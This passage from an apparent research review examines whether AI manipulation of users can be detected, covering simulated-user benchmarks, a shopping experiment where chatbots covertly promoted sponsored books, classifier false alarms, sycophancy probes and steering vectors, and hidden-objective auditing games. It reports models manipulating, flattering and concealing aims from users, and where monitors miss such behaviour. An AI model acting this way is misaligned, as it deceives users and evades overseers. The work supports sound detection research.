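The experiments are therefore good evidence against counting familiar manipulative tactics to measure influence. They don't refute premise 5, which requires only that some readable signs track the effect. Counting tactics is still worthwhile because it can reveal failed attempts at manipulation, which developers should want to know about if manipulation is wrong because it undermines someone's reasoning. Measuring influence and finding manipulation attempts need different detectors, since a count of factual claims would flag a good teacher as manipulative and a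 count of guilt trips would miss a chatbot that persuades with misleading statistics.

### Benchmarks with simulated users

By contrast, *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that uses simulated people, found that the more a model manipulated, the less the simulated user resisted, with a correlation of about −0.89. Its 1,000 scenarios were written with the help of a language model and include one in which someone close to retirement must choose between safe deposits and riskier investments. GPT-4o played the user in a four-turn conversation with each of 13 models, and another instance of GPT-4o scored the conversations for 15 manipulative strategies. Of the individual strategies, emotional blackmail (−0.81) and encouraging dependency (−0.73) had the strongest correlations with lower resistance.

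This is much weaker evidence about people than the DeepMind result. A language model told to play a user with a psychological weakness may give in because the role seems to require it. The correlation comes from 65 averages, one for each model in each of five kinds of scenario, so it doesn't show that the scores could identify which individual conversations changed the simulated user's mind. The judge also read the private reasoning each model wrote before replying, which a user or outside auditor may not be able to see.

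Simulated users can also change how a model behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model, the share of Gemini's replies containing manipulative cues rose from 30.3 to 64.5 per cent under explicit steering and from 8.8 to 22.3 per cent under non-explicit steering. Explicit steering still produced more cues, so a developer could use simulations to compare instructions, but would overestimate how often real users encounter manipulation.

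*CogManip* is more useful for deciding what a classifier should read. Vague or evasive answers were most common early in the conversations, invented facts and false authority in the middle, and emotional pressure towards the end. A classifier that checked only the first few replies would miss much of the emotional pressure. The system prompt also mattered. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy lowered its emotional blackmail score by about 1 point out of 10, while similar instructions barely changed how much GPT-5.4's simulated user resisted. An auditor who tests a model with one system prompt can't assume the results apply to every product built on it.

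### Signs in a shopping assistant's recommendations

An experiment on shopping found signs in the text that tracked people's choices. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly chose a fifth of the books they saw to be sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

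| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listing sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

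Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The overall score is the average across all participants. A book picked at random would be sponsored about 20 per cent of the time. The instruction to promote made a large difference, while the conversational format alone made little.

To find out how the chatbots promoted sponsored books, Salvi and colleagues read samples of the conversations and drew up a list of 11 strategies. Three language models then labelled every book description, and a strategy counted only if all three found it. In the version without labels or concealment, descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. The chatbots often added warnings or reservations to their descriptions of the other books, or described them so flatly that readers had little reason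 to want them. They rarely gave demonstrably false praise.

People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot played down the alternatives in these ways. Superlatives predicted their choices poorly because the chatbot used them for nearly every sponsored book. A classifier trained to detect gushing sales talk would have found plenty of it without identifying which conversations influenced people's choices.

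Telling the chatbots to hide their aim reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 20.5 percentage points. When Salvi and colleagues adjusted for the chatbots' strategies and for simpler features of the text, such as length and confident language, the difference shrank to 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. The measured features therefore accounted for more than 90 per cent of the difference between open and hidden promotion.

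This is the best evidence here that the words of a conversation can show how much it influences people. But it is a correlation, because the chatbots chose their strategies in response to each shopper. For instance, a shopper who says a lot about their tastes may both invite more personal recommendations and be easier to please. The 90 per cent also applies only to the gap between two ways of promoting books, not to the whole effect of promotion, and the experiment covered only one cheap product.

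Human raters agreed about these strategies far more than the experts agreed with anyone about Gemini's cues. On 75 descriptions, their agreement averaged 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, another scale on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The two studies used different measures and samples, but the shopping raters probably agreed more partly because they could check the catalogue entry to see whether a chatbot had inflated a rating or invented an award. Deciding whether a warning about a policy is excessive requires a judgement about the policy.

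The influence in this experiment could be detected from the text, but mainly by someone who had access to many conversations and knew what the chatbot might be selling. A shopper might see a long, warm description of one book and a short, flat description of another, but the second book may simply be duller. An auditor with the list of sponsored books could compare thousands of descriptions and see that the sponsored books, which were picked at random, consistently got better treatment. Without the list, the auditor would have to notice that the chatbot kept favouring certain products over similar ones.

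### What users notice

In one study, most users did not notice when a chatbot was promoting sponsored books. Only 22.3 per cent of participants reported any bias when the promotion was unlabelled, and 14.6 per cent did when the chatbot hid its aim. Those who noticed could usually name the promoted books, with 80 per cent of their answers correct in the first case and 68 per cent in the second, so the main difficulty was becoming suspicious at all. The study's figures imply that about one in ten participants suspected bias even when the search page or chatbot did no more than list sponsored books first, so hidden persuasion made people barely more suspicious than that.

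Participants in the DeepMind experiments also overestimated how balanced and objective the chatbot was about policy. Gemini argued for one side under both non-explicit and explicit steering, yet participants rated its balance and objectivity at 3.7 and 3.5 on average, respectively, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings differed by only 0.2 points even though Gemini used more than three times as many manipulative cues under explicit steering.

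People seem no better at spotting AI influence when they don't know they're in a study. In the Reddit field experiment on r/ChangeMyView, the researchers reported that no user raised the concern that AI might have written the experiment's comments. This is weaker evidence than the shopping result, because nobody asked the users, and some may have had doubts they didn't share.

Labeling AI-written text could help if the main problem is that people don't suspect AI influence, but the evidence is discouraging. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The labels made no detectable difference to how far the messages changed people's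 views, which makes sense if people judge policy arguments by their content.

The shopping labels disclosed more, identifying the sponsored books and warning that the chatbot would promote some products. They nearly doubled the detection score, yet more than half of participants still chose a sponsored book. That share was 5.7 percentage points lower with the labels, a drop too small to distinguish from chance, but a rough 95 per cent interval runs from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so the labels may have helped somewhat. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed which books were sponsored but did not treat the chatbot's reasons as sales talk. In the British policy experiment, a notice showing people a chatbot's exact instructions did reduce persuasion, so a more detailed disclosure may work better, at least for politics.

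Full disclosure afterward changed few decisions. At the end, participants chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, then chose again after learning which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the versions where the chatbot promoted books, compared with 1 point for the search page. Before the disclosure, people kept their books at similar rates in every version, so most of those the chatbot steered were apparently satisfied with the result. Satisfied users have little reason to report a problem, which limits what developers can learn from complaints.

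### False alarms when manipulation is rare

If users don't notice, software has to do the detecting. In the earlier example, where one conversation in 100 was manipulative, only about 15 per cent of the detector's alarms were correct. Suppose instead that the rate is one in 1,000. A classifier catches 95 per cent of these (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 98 per cent of the rest (its specificity). In a million conversations:

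- 1,000 are manipulative, and the classifier flags 950 of them.
- 999,000 are harmless, and it flags 2 per cent of them, or 19,980.
- Only 950 of the 20,930 alarms are correct, which is 4.5 per cent.

Published test results can hide this problem, because manipulation is common in the test sets. *Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques* (2024) tested GPT-4o on dialogues that three reviewers had classified unanimously. Given a few examples, the model caught 98 per cent of the manipulative dialogues, and 75 per cent of the dialogues it flagged were manipulative. Its accuracy of 76 per cent implies that about two-thirds of the dialogues were manipulative, and that it wrongly flagged around 70 per cent of the harmless ones. If only one dialogue in 1,000 were manipulative, about one flag in 700 would be correct. Newer models may do better,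 but the share of their flags that are correct will also depend on how common manipulation is.

A second classifier can reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first, made unrelated mistakes, and reviewed the 20,930 flagged conversations, 69 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct. But two language models are likely to make some of the same mistakes, such as treating a real deadline as false urgency. A single classifier would need a specificity of about 99.9 per cent for half of its alarms to be correct.

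A classifier that is unreliable about individual conversations can still compare large groups of them. Suppose a new version of a model raises the true rate of manipulation from one conversation in 1,000 to five. The share of flagged conversations would rise from 2.09 to 2.47 per cent. With 50,000 conversations from each version, chance would almost never produce a difference that large. If the classifier's error rates stayed the same, the developer could infer that manipulation had become more common without knowing which conversations were flagged correctly. Those error rates could change if the new model wrote in a different style.

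### Monitoring real conversations

Developers have started to run classifiers on real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. A language model rated how much each one could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, and the researchers checked such ratings against human labels. They found severe potential for distortion in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, with higher rates in conversations about personal subjects such as relationships.

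A rate this low means the classifier wrongly flags few conversations, since it can't wrongly flag more than it flags in total, but most of its flags could still be wrong. If the true rate were one in 10,000 and the classifier flagged one in 1,000, at least nine in ten flags would be false alarms. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain only about one severe case, so human reviewers need to read many flagged conversations to find the false alarms, and far more unflagged ones to estimate how many cases the classifier misses.

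A judge's accuracy on one kind of conversation may not carry over to another. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy experiments, because they had validated their judge only on policy. Ordinary conversation logs cover homework, recipes, break-ups and medical worries, and a phrase that is manipulative in one context may be harmless in another.

Even an accurate classifier can find only influence that shows up in the log. A later message may reveal an effect, as when a user returns to say they sent the angry email the chatbot drafted, but a user may also change their mind without mentioning it.

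## Detecting influence inside the model

A developer can also look for signs of influence in the model's activations, which the log does not record. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a model's layers produce as it processes text, with each layer computing its list from the previous one. If these numbers differed reliably between conversations that change people and conversations that don't, premise 5 could be true even where the words contain few signs of influence.

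### How probes and steering vectors work

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as sycophancy, from activations. Researchers train one in three steps:

1. They collect replies or whole conversations and label each one, for example as sycophantic or honest.
2. They run the text through a model and record the activations at one layer.
3. They fit a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

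A real layer produces thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose two sycophantic replies have activations of (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two honest replies have (0, 2) and (2, 4). Training might give the first number a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −0.5, and add a constant of −1. A new reply with activations of (3, 2) then scores (1 × 3) − (0.5 × 2) − 1 = 1. The formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)) converts this score into a 73 per cent probability of sycophancy.

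A steering vector comes from the same kind of data. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, use the usual formula:

vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

In the example, this is (4, 2) − (1, 3) = (3, −1). To make the model more sycophantic, researchers add a multiple of the vector to its activations while it writes. Adding half of it to (3, 2) gives (4.5, 1.5). Subtracting it should make the model less sycophantic. Researchers can also use the vector to measure sycophancy, by calculating how far along its direction a reply lies. The new reply is 70 per cent of the way from the honest average to the sycophantic one.

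Reading activations shows only that a pattern accompanies a trait. Steering changes the pattern and shows whether the model's behaviour changes too, which is much closer to the experiments Woodward requires.

### Following persuasion through a conversation

In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes to recognise whether a persuader had succeeded, the personality of the person being persuaded, and whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, with about 100 examples for each label.

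The success probe was tested on 186 conversations between GPT-powered characters and 401 in which one speaker asked another to donate to Save the Children. The 232 successful charity conversations were between real people, but GPT-4.1 wrote some of the 169 unsuccessful ones because most of the original conversations had succeeded.

The probe was most accurate around the middle of the charity conversations, when people usually said whether they would donate. In the simulated conversations, the characters usually decided at the end. At the second-to-last turn, the probe ranked every successful conversation above every unsuccessful one.

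This suggests that the probe mainly recognised agreement that people had already expressed. In one failed attempt, the probe's estimate of success fell sharply when the person wrote "I just can't see doing that", then rose again when the two exchanged friendly goodbyes. The probe could help an auditor find the turning point in a long log, but the auditor could often learn the same thing from the person's own words. The labels also recorded only whether people donated, so someone who would have given money anyway counted as persuaded.

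The personality probes identified many of the unsuccessful conversations earlier, from low agreeableness or high neuroticism scores at the third to fifth turns, with few false alarms. But the opposite scores did not reliably identify successful conversations, and GPT-4.1 may have made the people who refused sound more hostile than real people would.

Jaipersaud and colleagues also compared the probes with prompting a language model. When they asked Llama-3.2-3B, the small model whose activations the probes read, whether persuasion had succeeded, its best results were almost as good as the probe's. Neither method was consistently better at judging personality. The probes matched GPT-4.1-Nano's judgements about strategy more closely than prompting did, but this doesn't show that they were right, because a GPT-4 model and a human annotator agreed poorly on strategy (a kappa of 0.33). The probes'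 clearest advantage was speed, because they can reuse activations that a model has already computed.

Jaipersaud and colleagues gave Llama finished transcripts of these conversations, none of which it had written, so their probes were in effect a low-compute way of classifying text. The experiment supports the idea that text contains signs of persuasion, but it doesn't show whether the persuading model's activations contain signs that are missing from its words.

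### Persona vectors for sycophancy

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method automatically turns a written description of a trait into contrasting replies and calculates the vector from them. Researchers can then use the vector to monitor or change the trait.

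A vector for a trait depends on how the trait is described. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines sycophancy as putting user satisfaction first through praise and agreement. A vector based on this definition could combine praise and agreement, although a chatbot can agree with someone without praising them.

A developer could use the vector to monitor a long conversation and see when the model becomes more sycophantic. It could also help predict how training data will change a model. For example, before training on replies that users had liked, a developer could compare the average position of those replies along the vector with that of the model's usual replies to the same questions. If the liked replies were much further towards sycophancy, training on them would probably make the model more sycophantic. This would help with premise 4 as well as premise 5, but only for traits the developer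 had thought to measure.

One vector may not capture everything that makes a model sycophantic. Kelkar and colleagues took existing vectors for three roles (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) and added them to two models answering philosophical questions after a user had stated an opinion. On average, the role vectors reduced the models' preference for the user's answer 68 per cent as much as a purpose-built sycophancy vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98 per cent as much in Qwen 3 32B. Yet the role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the sycophancy vector, with cosine similarities between −0.17 and 0.17 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction).

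In Gemma, the similarities were zero or slightly positive. Adding a role vector therefore either didn't move the activations along the sycophancy vector or moved them slightly towards sycophancy, even though the model's answers became less sycophantic. A monitor that measured only the sycophancy vector at that layer would have missed the improvement, and might also miss a change for the worse.

Steering can also work for reasons unrelated to the trait. In Qwen, random vectors of the same strength reduced sycophancy by roughly a third to a half as much as the role vectors did, so part of the role vectors' effect may have come from disturbing the model rather than making it more sceptical.

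### Four weeks with a steered chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) used steering to link a setting inside a model with its effects on people. The study focused on relationship-seeking, in which a chatbot behaves like a friend by joking, expressing emotions, claiming personal experiences and taking an interest in the user's life. Gausen treats relationship-seeking as one of the three main capabilities behind AI influence, along with persuasion and deception.

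Kirk and colleagues trained the vector rather than averaging activations. They used 15,896 examples, each with a friendly and a detached reply, and adjusted the vector until adding it made the friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made the detached ones more likely. They then applied it to Llama-3.1-70B at strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model behaved normally, and at 1 it was most relationship-seeking. In a preliminary experiment with 297 people, ratings of the model's friendliness rose steadily with the strength, while ratings of its coherence did not detectably change.

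The main experiment used steering instead of a system prompt so that participants would find it hard to talk the chatbot out of the behaviour they had been assigned. When simulated users asked a chatbot to change its style halfway through a conversation, prompted models shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points.

In that experiment, 1,996 British adults began talking to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday, and 1,820 completed all four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five strengths, to emotional topics or policy debates, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a separate experiment, 1,506 people had a single session and, about a month later, answered more questions.

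The table compares people who talked to a relationship-seeking version (0.5 or 1) with those who talked to a detached one (−0.5 or −1).

| Outcome in the four-week experiment | Difference, in points out of 100 (95% interval where reported) |
|---|---|
| Found the AI engaging | 7.40 (5.35 to 9.45) |
| Found the AI helpful | 0.22 (−1.85 to 2.29) |
| Felt understood by the AI | 10.34 |
| Felt sad when the week's conversations ended | 6.04 |
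| Relied on the AI | 2.71 |
| Saw the AI as a friend rather than a tool | 14.48 (11.67 to 17.28) |
| Intended to seek AI companionship in future | 5.83 (3.20 to 8.46) |
| Believed that AI is conscious | 4.93 |

Because the strength was assigned at random, we can conclude that it caused these differences. It changed people's beliefs about AI in general as well as their feelings about one chatbot, but it had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health.

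#### More steering did not always mean more influence

Engagement, attachment, interest in future companionship and seeing the AI as a friend were all highest at a strength of 0.5 rather than at 1, while belief that AI is conscious rose steadily with strength. The experiment tested only five strengths, so it can't locate the peaks precisely, but a very relationship-seeking chatbot clearly put some people off.

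A monitor that treated more relationship-seeking as more influence would wrongly rank the version at 1 above the version at 0.5. A developer who knew the shape of the curve could correct this error, so the influence is still structured. But the curve has to come from an experiment on people, because the activations alone don't show where the peak is.

In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the detached ones, but by the twentieth the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Over the same period, sadness at the end of the week's conversations grew, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues compare this to how people can keep wanting something even as they enjoy it less. In their study, 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Relationship-seeking versions produced about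 one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, though the evidence for this increase was only moderately strong.

A month after a single session, relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on people's beliefs about AI consciousness or their plans to seek AI companionship. These effects are therefore plausibly emergent in the interactive sense, and a developer who tested people only once could miss them.

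Talking about emotional topics instead of policy raised reliance on the AI by 8.61 points, about three times as much as relationship-seeking did. At the end of the experiment, participants could spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 per cent did. On average, relationship-seeking versions did not detectably change this choice, partly because many people also said goodbye to the most detached version. Signs that predict attachment may therefore not predict what people do.

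#### What this means for a detector

This is the strongest evidence that something inside a model can track influence, but the researchers set the strength of relationship-seeking themselves. Premise 5 also requires measuring relationship-seeking in an ordinary model's activations and using that measurement to predict how attached people will become, which they did not do.

Strengthening the vector made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9 to 88.6 per cent as the vector's strength rose from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than participants experienced. Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar increase when they trained models to be warmer. Some of the effects on people may therefore have come from flattery and agreement, and a monitor built to detect only friendliness could miss a flattering chatbot with a cold tone.

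The results also concern relationships with AI, not persuasion on other subjects. Participants discussed moral dilemmas and charitable donations too, but Kirk and colleagues left those results for a separate paper. *Personalized to Persuade*, a 2026 experiment on people, found that neither warmth nor tailoring answers to the user's situation made an AI more persuasive. A direction for warmth could therefore measure warmth perfectly and still be a poor measure of persuasion, much as counts of manipulative cues failed to predict belief change in the DeepMind experiments.

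### When a probe reads something else

A probe can also learn the wrong property. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier probes that seemed to recognise true statements but failed when the statements were changed in simple ways, such as by adding "not". They may have learned something that merely accompanied truth in their training examples. Similarly, if most successful attempts at persuasion in a training set were about charity and most failed ones were about politics, a probe for persuasion could learn to recognise charity instead.

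Researchers can check whether a probe is responding only to wording. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) trained probes to recognise what a speaker intended. It matched the wording of its examples, tested the probes on phrasings that were not in the training data, and compared them with a classifier that only counts words. If counting words works equally well, the activations add nothing useful. The best test for influence would use topics absent from the probe's training data and people whose opinions researchers had measured before and after the conversation.

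A pattern that separates two kinds of reply may also not control the model's behaviour. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested steering on 50 behaviours and found that how clearly a vector separated examples did not predict how well steering worked. Steering can also fail to produce a behaviour that retraining can produce. Chang and colleagues reliably increased unprompted persuasion only when they retrained the model.

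This doesn't refute premise 5, because a detector can use a feature that correlates with influence without causing it. But if a developer trains the model to score better on such a probe, the training may change that feature and leave the influence as it was.

### Using the results on other models

Results from one model don't always apply to another. Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits in two open models. Steering increased sycophancy in both, but it substantially increased 16 of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B and only seven in gpt-oss-20b. gpt-oss-20b also refused to write the evil replies needed to calculate a vector for evil, although a vector from a retrained version of the model worked.

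A vector's effect can even reverse between models. Kelkar and colleagues reduced sycophancy in Gemma by adding vectors for a scientist and a contrarian, but in Qwen they had to subtract them. Vectors may carry over better between versions of the same model. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), a sycophancy vector taken very early in a model's initial training still increased sycophancy at the end.

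A developer could therefore use the same method on each new model but would need to recalculate the vector and check that it still worked. The effects on people might need checking too, since nobody knows whether people's attachment to a more capable model than Llama-3.1-70B would peak at the same level of relationship-seeking. Premise 5 could then hold for each model separately, but monitoring would not replace experiments on people.

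Outside auditors have a further problem, because companies rarely let them read the activations of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra.

Kirk and colleagues offer a partial workaround. They used GPT-4.1 to score the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, then compared the scores with those of the steered Llama. The median model from 2025 matched a steering strength of 0.28 (0.22 to 0.39), between the unsteered Llama and the version that produced the most attachment. An auditor could place a closed model on this scale using only its text. The estimate would be useful only if models with the same score affected people in the same way, which the comparison did not test.

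An auditor could also run a closed model's transcripts through an open model and apply a probe, as Jaipersaud and colleagues did with conversations that Llama had not written. This could reduce the computation needed to search many conversations, but it would miss anything in the closed model's activations that did not affect its words.

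## Experiments that could decide the question

Most of the experiments described so far measure how much an AI influences people, and few could show whether a short list of features explains the result. Researchers could design experiments for which the two views lead to different predictions.

### A prediction contest

If a few features govern influence, someone who knows them should be able to forecast the effect of a conversation that nobody has tested. Researchers could check this in four steps:

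1. They choose a fixed list of at most ten features, such as the number of claims, whether the AI's position is true, and how much people already know about the subject.
2. They estimate each feature's effect, and a few interactions, from existing experiments.
3. They publish forecasts for a set of new experiments before anyone runs them.
4. They compare the errors with those of two rival forecasts. One always predicts the average effect from past experiments. The other comes from an opaque predictor, such as a neural network trained on thousands of conversations, which can use any pattern in the text even if nobody can say what the pattern is.

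The new experiments should cover models, topics, countries and outcomes that the old ones did not. This is a harder test than the one in *Levers*, where the program had learned from other conversations held under similar conditions.

The table shows three invented results. Each figure is the typical gap (the root mean square) between the forecast and the measured effect, in points on the 0-to-100 scale.

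| Forecast | Structured | Lawful but not decomposable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of past experiments | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Named features | 2.5 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Opaque predictor | 2.3 | 2.5 | 4.8 |

In the first column, the named features account for 1 − (2.5 ÷ 5)² = 75 per cent of the variation between the new experiments. That would be hard to reconcile with the view that no short list of features captures influence. In the second column, they account for only 8 per cent, while the opaque predictor accounts for 75 per cent. Influence would then follow rules that do not fit on a short list. In the third column, neither forecast is much use, so developers would have to measure each new model's effect on people. This result would be the least conclusive, because a better predictor might succeed later.

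Researchers should also score the forecasts separately for new models, topics, countries and outcomes. The features might work well for new topics but fail for new outcomes, as the petition experiments suggest, and a single score would hide this.

Each new experiment needs many participants. If changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 15 points and the AI and control groups have 500 people each, the measured effect will differ from the true one by about 1 point by chance. With 50 people in each group, the difference would be about 3 points, and even perfect forecasts would look less accurate than the best ones in the table.

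Forecasters need to see some of the chatbot's writing to count its claims, but a reply such as "I'm glad you agree" would reveal the result. They should therefore see only its replies to messages the researchers scripted. Researchers also have to choose which features to test, and if they search enough conversations for features that accompany persuasion, they will find some that fit by chance. *How to make causal inferences using texts* (2022) recommends discovering features in one part of the data and estimating their effects in the other.

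If the opaque predictor does better, researchers can try to learn from it. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) describes a way to find the feature of a text that drives an outcome and then nudge other texts in that direction. In its main example, a lecturer wants to know what kind of course catalogue description increases enrolment. Researchers could similarly nudge a chatbot's replies, test them on new people and try to name what had changed. If they can name it, the result might move from the second column to the first.

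### Rewriting replies to change one feature

Features that win a prediction contest may not cause changes in belief, just as a barometer predicts storms without causing them. Researchers can test for causes by varying each feature of a chatbot's replies independently and randomly assigning people to the different versions. For example, a reply about charging drivers to enter a city could make 5 or 15 claims, run to 150 or 300 words, and sound warm or neutral, for a total of eight versions.

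*Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (Fong and Grimmer, 2023) explains why random assignment isn't enough here. A researcher can assign a text but not a single feature of it, because changing one feature means changing the text, which may change other features too. In one of the paper's invented examples, a researcher asks whether negative campaign adverts reduce turnout. Two-thirds of the positive adverts discuss policy but only a quarter of the negative ones do, and discussing policy raises turnout. Negativity itself lowers turnout by 8 percentage points. Comparing people who saw negative and positive adverts gives a fall of 10.7 points, however many people take part, because some of the difference comes from the negative adverts discussing policy less often.

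Real experiments often run this risk. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 29 text-based survey experiments published in two leading political science journals between 2015 and 2019. In 66 per cent of them, a hidden feature of the text might have changed along with the one being studied, and 97 per cent used only one text for each condition.

Fong and Grimmer's remedy is to write many versions of a text. They tested whether reading about an earlier American commitment to Hong Kong made people more willing to support protesters there. They wrote 100 versions of the passage about the commitment and combined them with other arguments, giving more than 555,000 possible texts. The passage raised support by 5.2 points out of 100 in 2019 and 2.7 in 2020. A critic could object that texts about the commitment also mentioned dates more often, which might make the issue seem more important. Because they had used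 many texts instead of one per condition, Fong and Grimmer could measure mentions of dates afterwards and adjust for them without running the experiment again. The adjusted effects were 4.7 and 2.5 points.

#### Who should do the rewriting

Language models can write hundreds of versions faster than people can, but they rarely change just one thing. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that when they asked GPT-4o to change only a text's sentiment, it nearly always corrected typos as well. They therefore rewrite the text twice. In a study of warmth, a model would turn a warm reply cold and then turn the cold version warm again. Both rewrites would have corrected typos, so comparing them cancels out the corrections.

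Reber and colleagues prove that this works if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewriting and their effects add to the effect of the feature. Researchers can't safely assume either condition for persuasion. Adding claims usually lengthens a reply and removing them shortens it, so the unwanted change in length depends on the direction. The second condition rules out some of the interactions that the emergent view predicts, so a researcher who used this method to show that effects are additive would partly assume the answer. Reber and colleagues tested the method on reward models, not on people.

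Researchers can instead have people edit texts to vary one feature. In *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025) had some participants write political arguments and others edit them to change only how humble they sounded. They collected 6,994 ratings of the 1,830 texts. Raters found the humble versions less aggressive, but also less informative and less persuasive. Anyone can compare an original with its edited version to check what changed, which is not possible with a purely statistical correction. But ratings of how persuasive a text seems are weaker evidence than changes of opinion.

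Statistical corrections can help with text features that an experiment fails to control. But when Tierney and colleagues selected texts so that respectfulness distorted the comparison, methods based on language models recovered the true effect less well than simple word counts did. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) reports better results from using the numbers a model computes internally as it produces the text. This requires an open model, but researchers could apply the correction to a closed model's replies by having an open model reproduce them.

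#### What the results would mean

The experiment needs a control group that reads reworded replies with the same claims, length and warmth as the originals. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses a similar control in tests of language models, checking whether changing a feature has a larger effect than harmless rewording.

If AI influence is structured, adding ten claims to a reply should move opinions by a similar amount in most replies and on most topics, whereas if it is emergent, adding them should help some arguments and harm others, as O'Keefe and Hoeken found with human messages. A steady effect across several hundred replies would count strongly against the emergent view. If the extra claims had no more effect than rewording, or their effect often changed direction, the best-supported feature on the list would fail premise 2.

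In a longer conversation, each rewritten reply would also affect the messages that follow. To isolate each reply's immediate effect, researchers could choose the version at random at each turn and ask for the person's opinion right after the reply. They would still not know how much these features contribute to the differences between real chatbots.

### Blind audits

Researchers can test whether influence leaves detectable signs by asking auditors to look for it. One team prepares 20 versions of a model and gives ten of them a covert aim, such as making users doubt a particular vaccine. The other ten get a harmless instruction or a similar amount of harmless training, so that auditors can't succeed just by noticing that a model has changed. Auditors know that half the models have a covert aim, but not which models or what the aims are. Some auditors see only text, and others can also read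 the models' activations. An auditor who picked ten models at random would find eight or more of those with covert aims about once in 87 attempts.

AI safety researchers already run "auditing games" of this general kind, in which one team gives a model a hidden objective and others try to discover it. They have begun to develop tools for these games. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) reports that models without post-training can detect things that prompted classifiers miss. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes retraining a limited number of parameters on a small, fixed set of examples. In controlled settings, this brought out hidden behaviours even when the auditor didn't know what triggered them. Nobody has yet shown that this method works better than other auditing methods.

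Some of the covert aims should be pursued through styles of persuasion that the auditors haven't practised on. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) gave AI assistants an objective to pursue with customers. Open models pushed the customer towards it in 54 per cent of replies when the objective was overt, 26 per cent when they had to hide it, and 21 per cent when they had to hide it by using only plain facts. One detector scored 95.5 per cent on covert pushing after training on examples of it, but only 61.2 per cent after training on overt pushing, where guessing would score 50 per cent. If the auditors found only familiar styles, they would have shown that they can recognise those styles, which isn't enough to support premise 5.

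Finding a covert aim doesn't show that a model influences people, so in a second stage researchers could randomly assign people to the 20 models, measure how much their beliefs change and compare the results with the auditors' predictions. If auditors identified the covert aims but couldn't predict which models changed people most, that would count against premise 5. If auditors who saw only text predicted the effects well, it would be hard to maintain that influence can't be detected from a conversation. Twenty models may be too few for this stage, because even a correlation of 0.6 between predicted and measured effects would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.8.

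This design provides little evidence about unintended influence, because someone planted every aim. Researchers could add models trained on users' approval without a planted aim. Nobody would know beforehand what those models had learned, so researchers could check the auditors' answers only against the measured effect on people.

### Breaking the feedback loop

To test whether influence builds up between a person and a chatbot, researchers need a comparison in which the chatbot doesn't respond to the person. One group could talk to a chatbot normally, while each person in a second group reads the replies the chatbot wrote to a randomly chosen member of the first. Both groups would read the same replies, but the replies would depend on the reader's own messages only in the first group.

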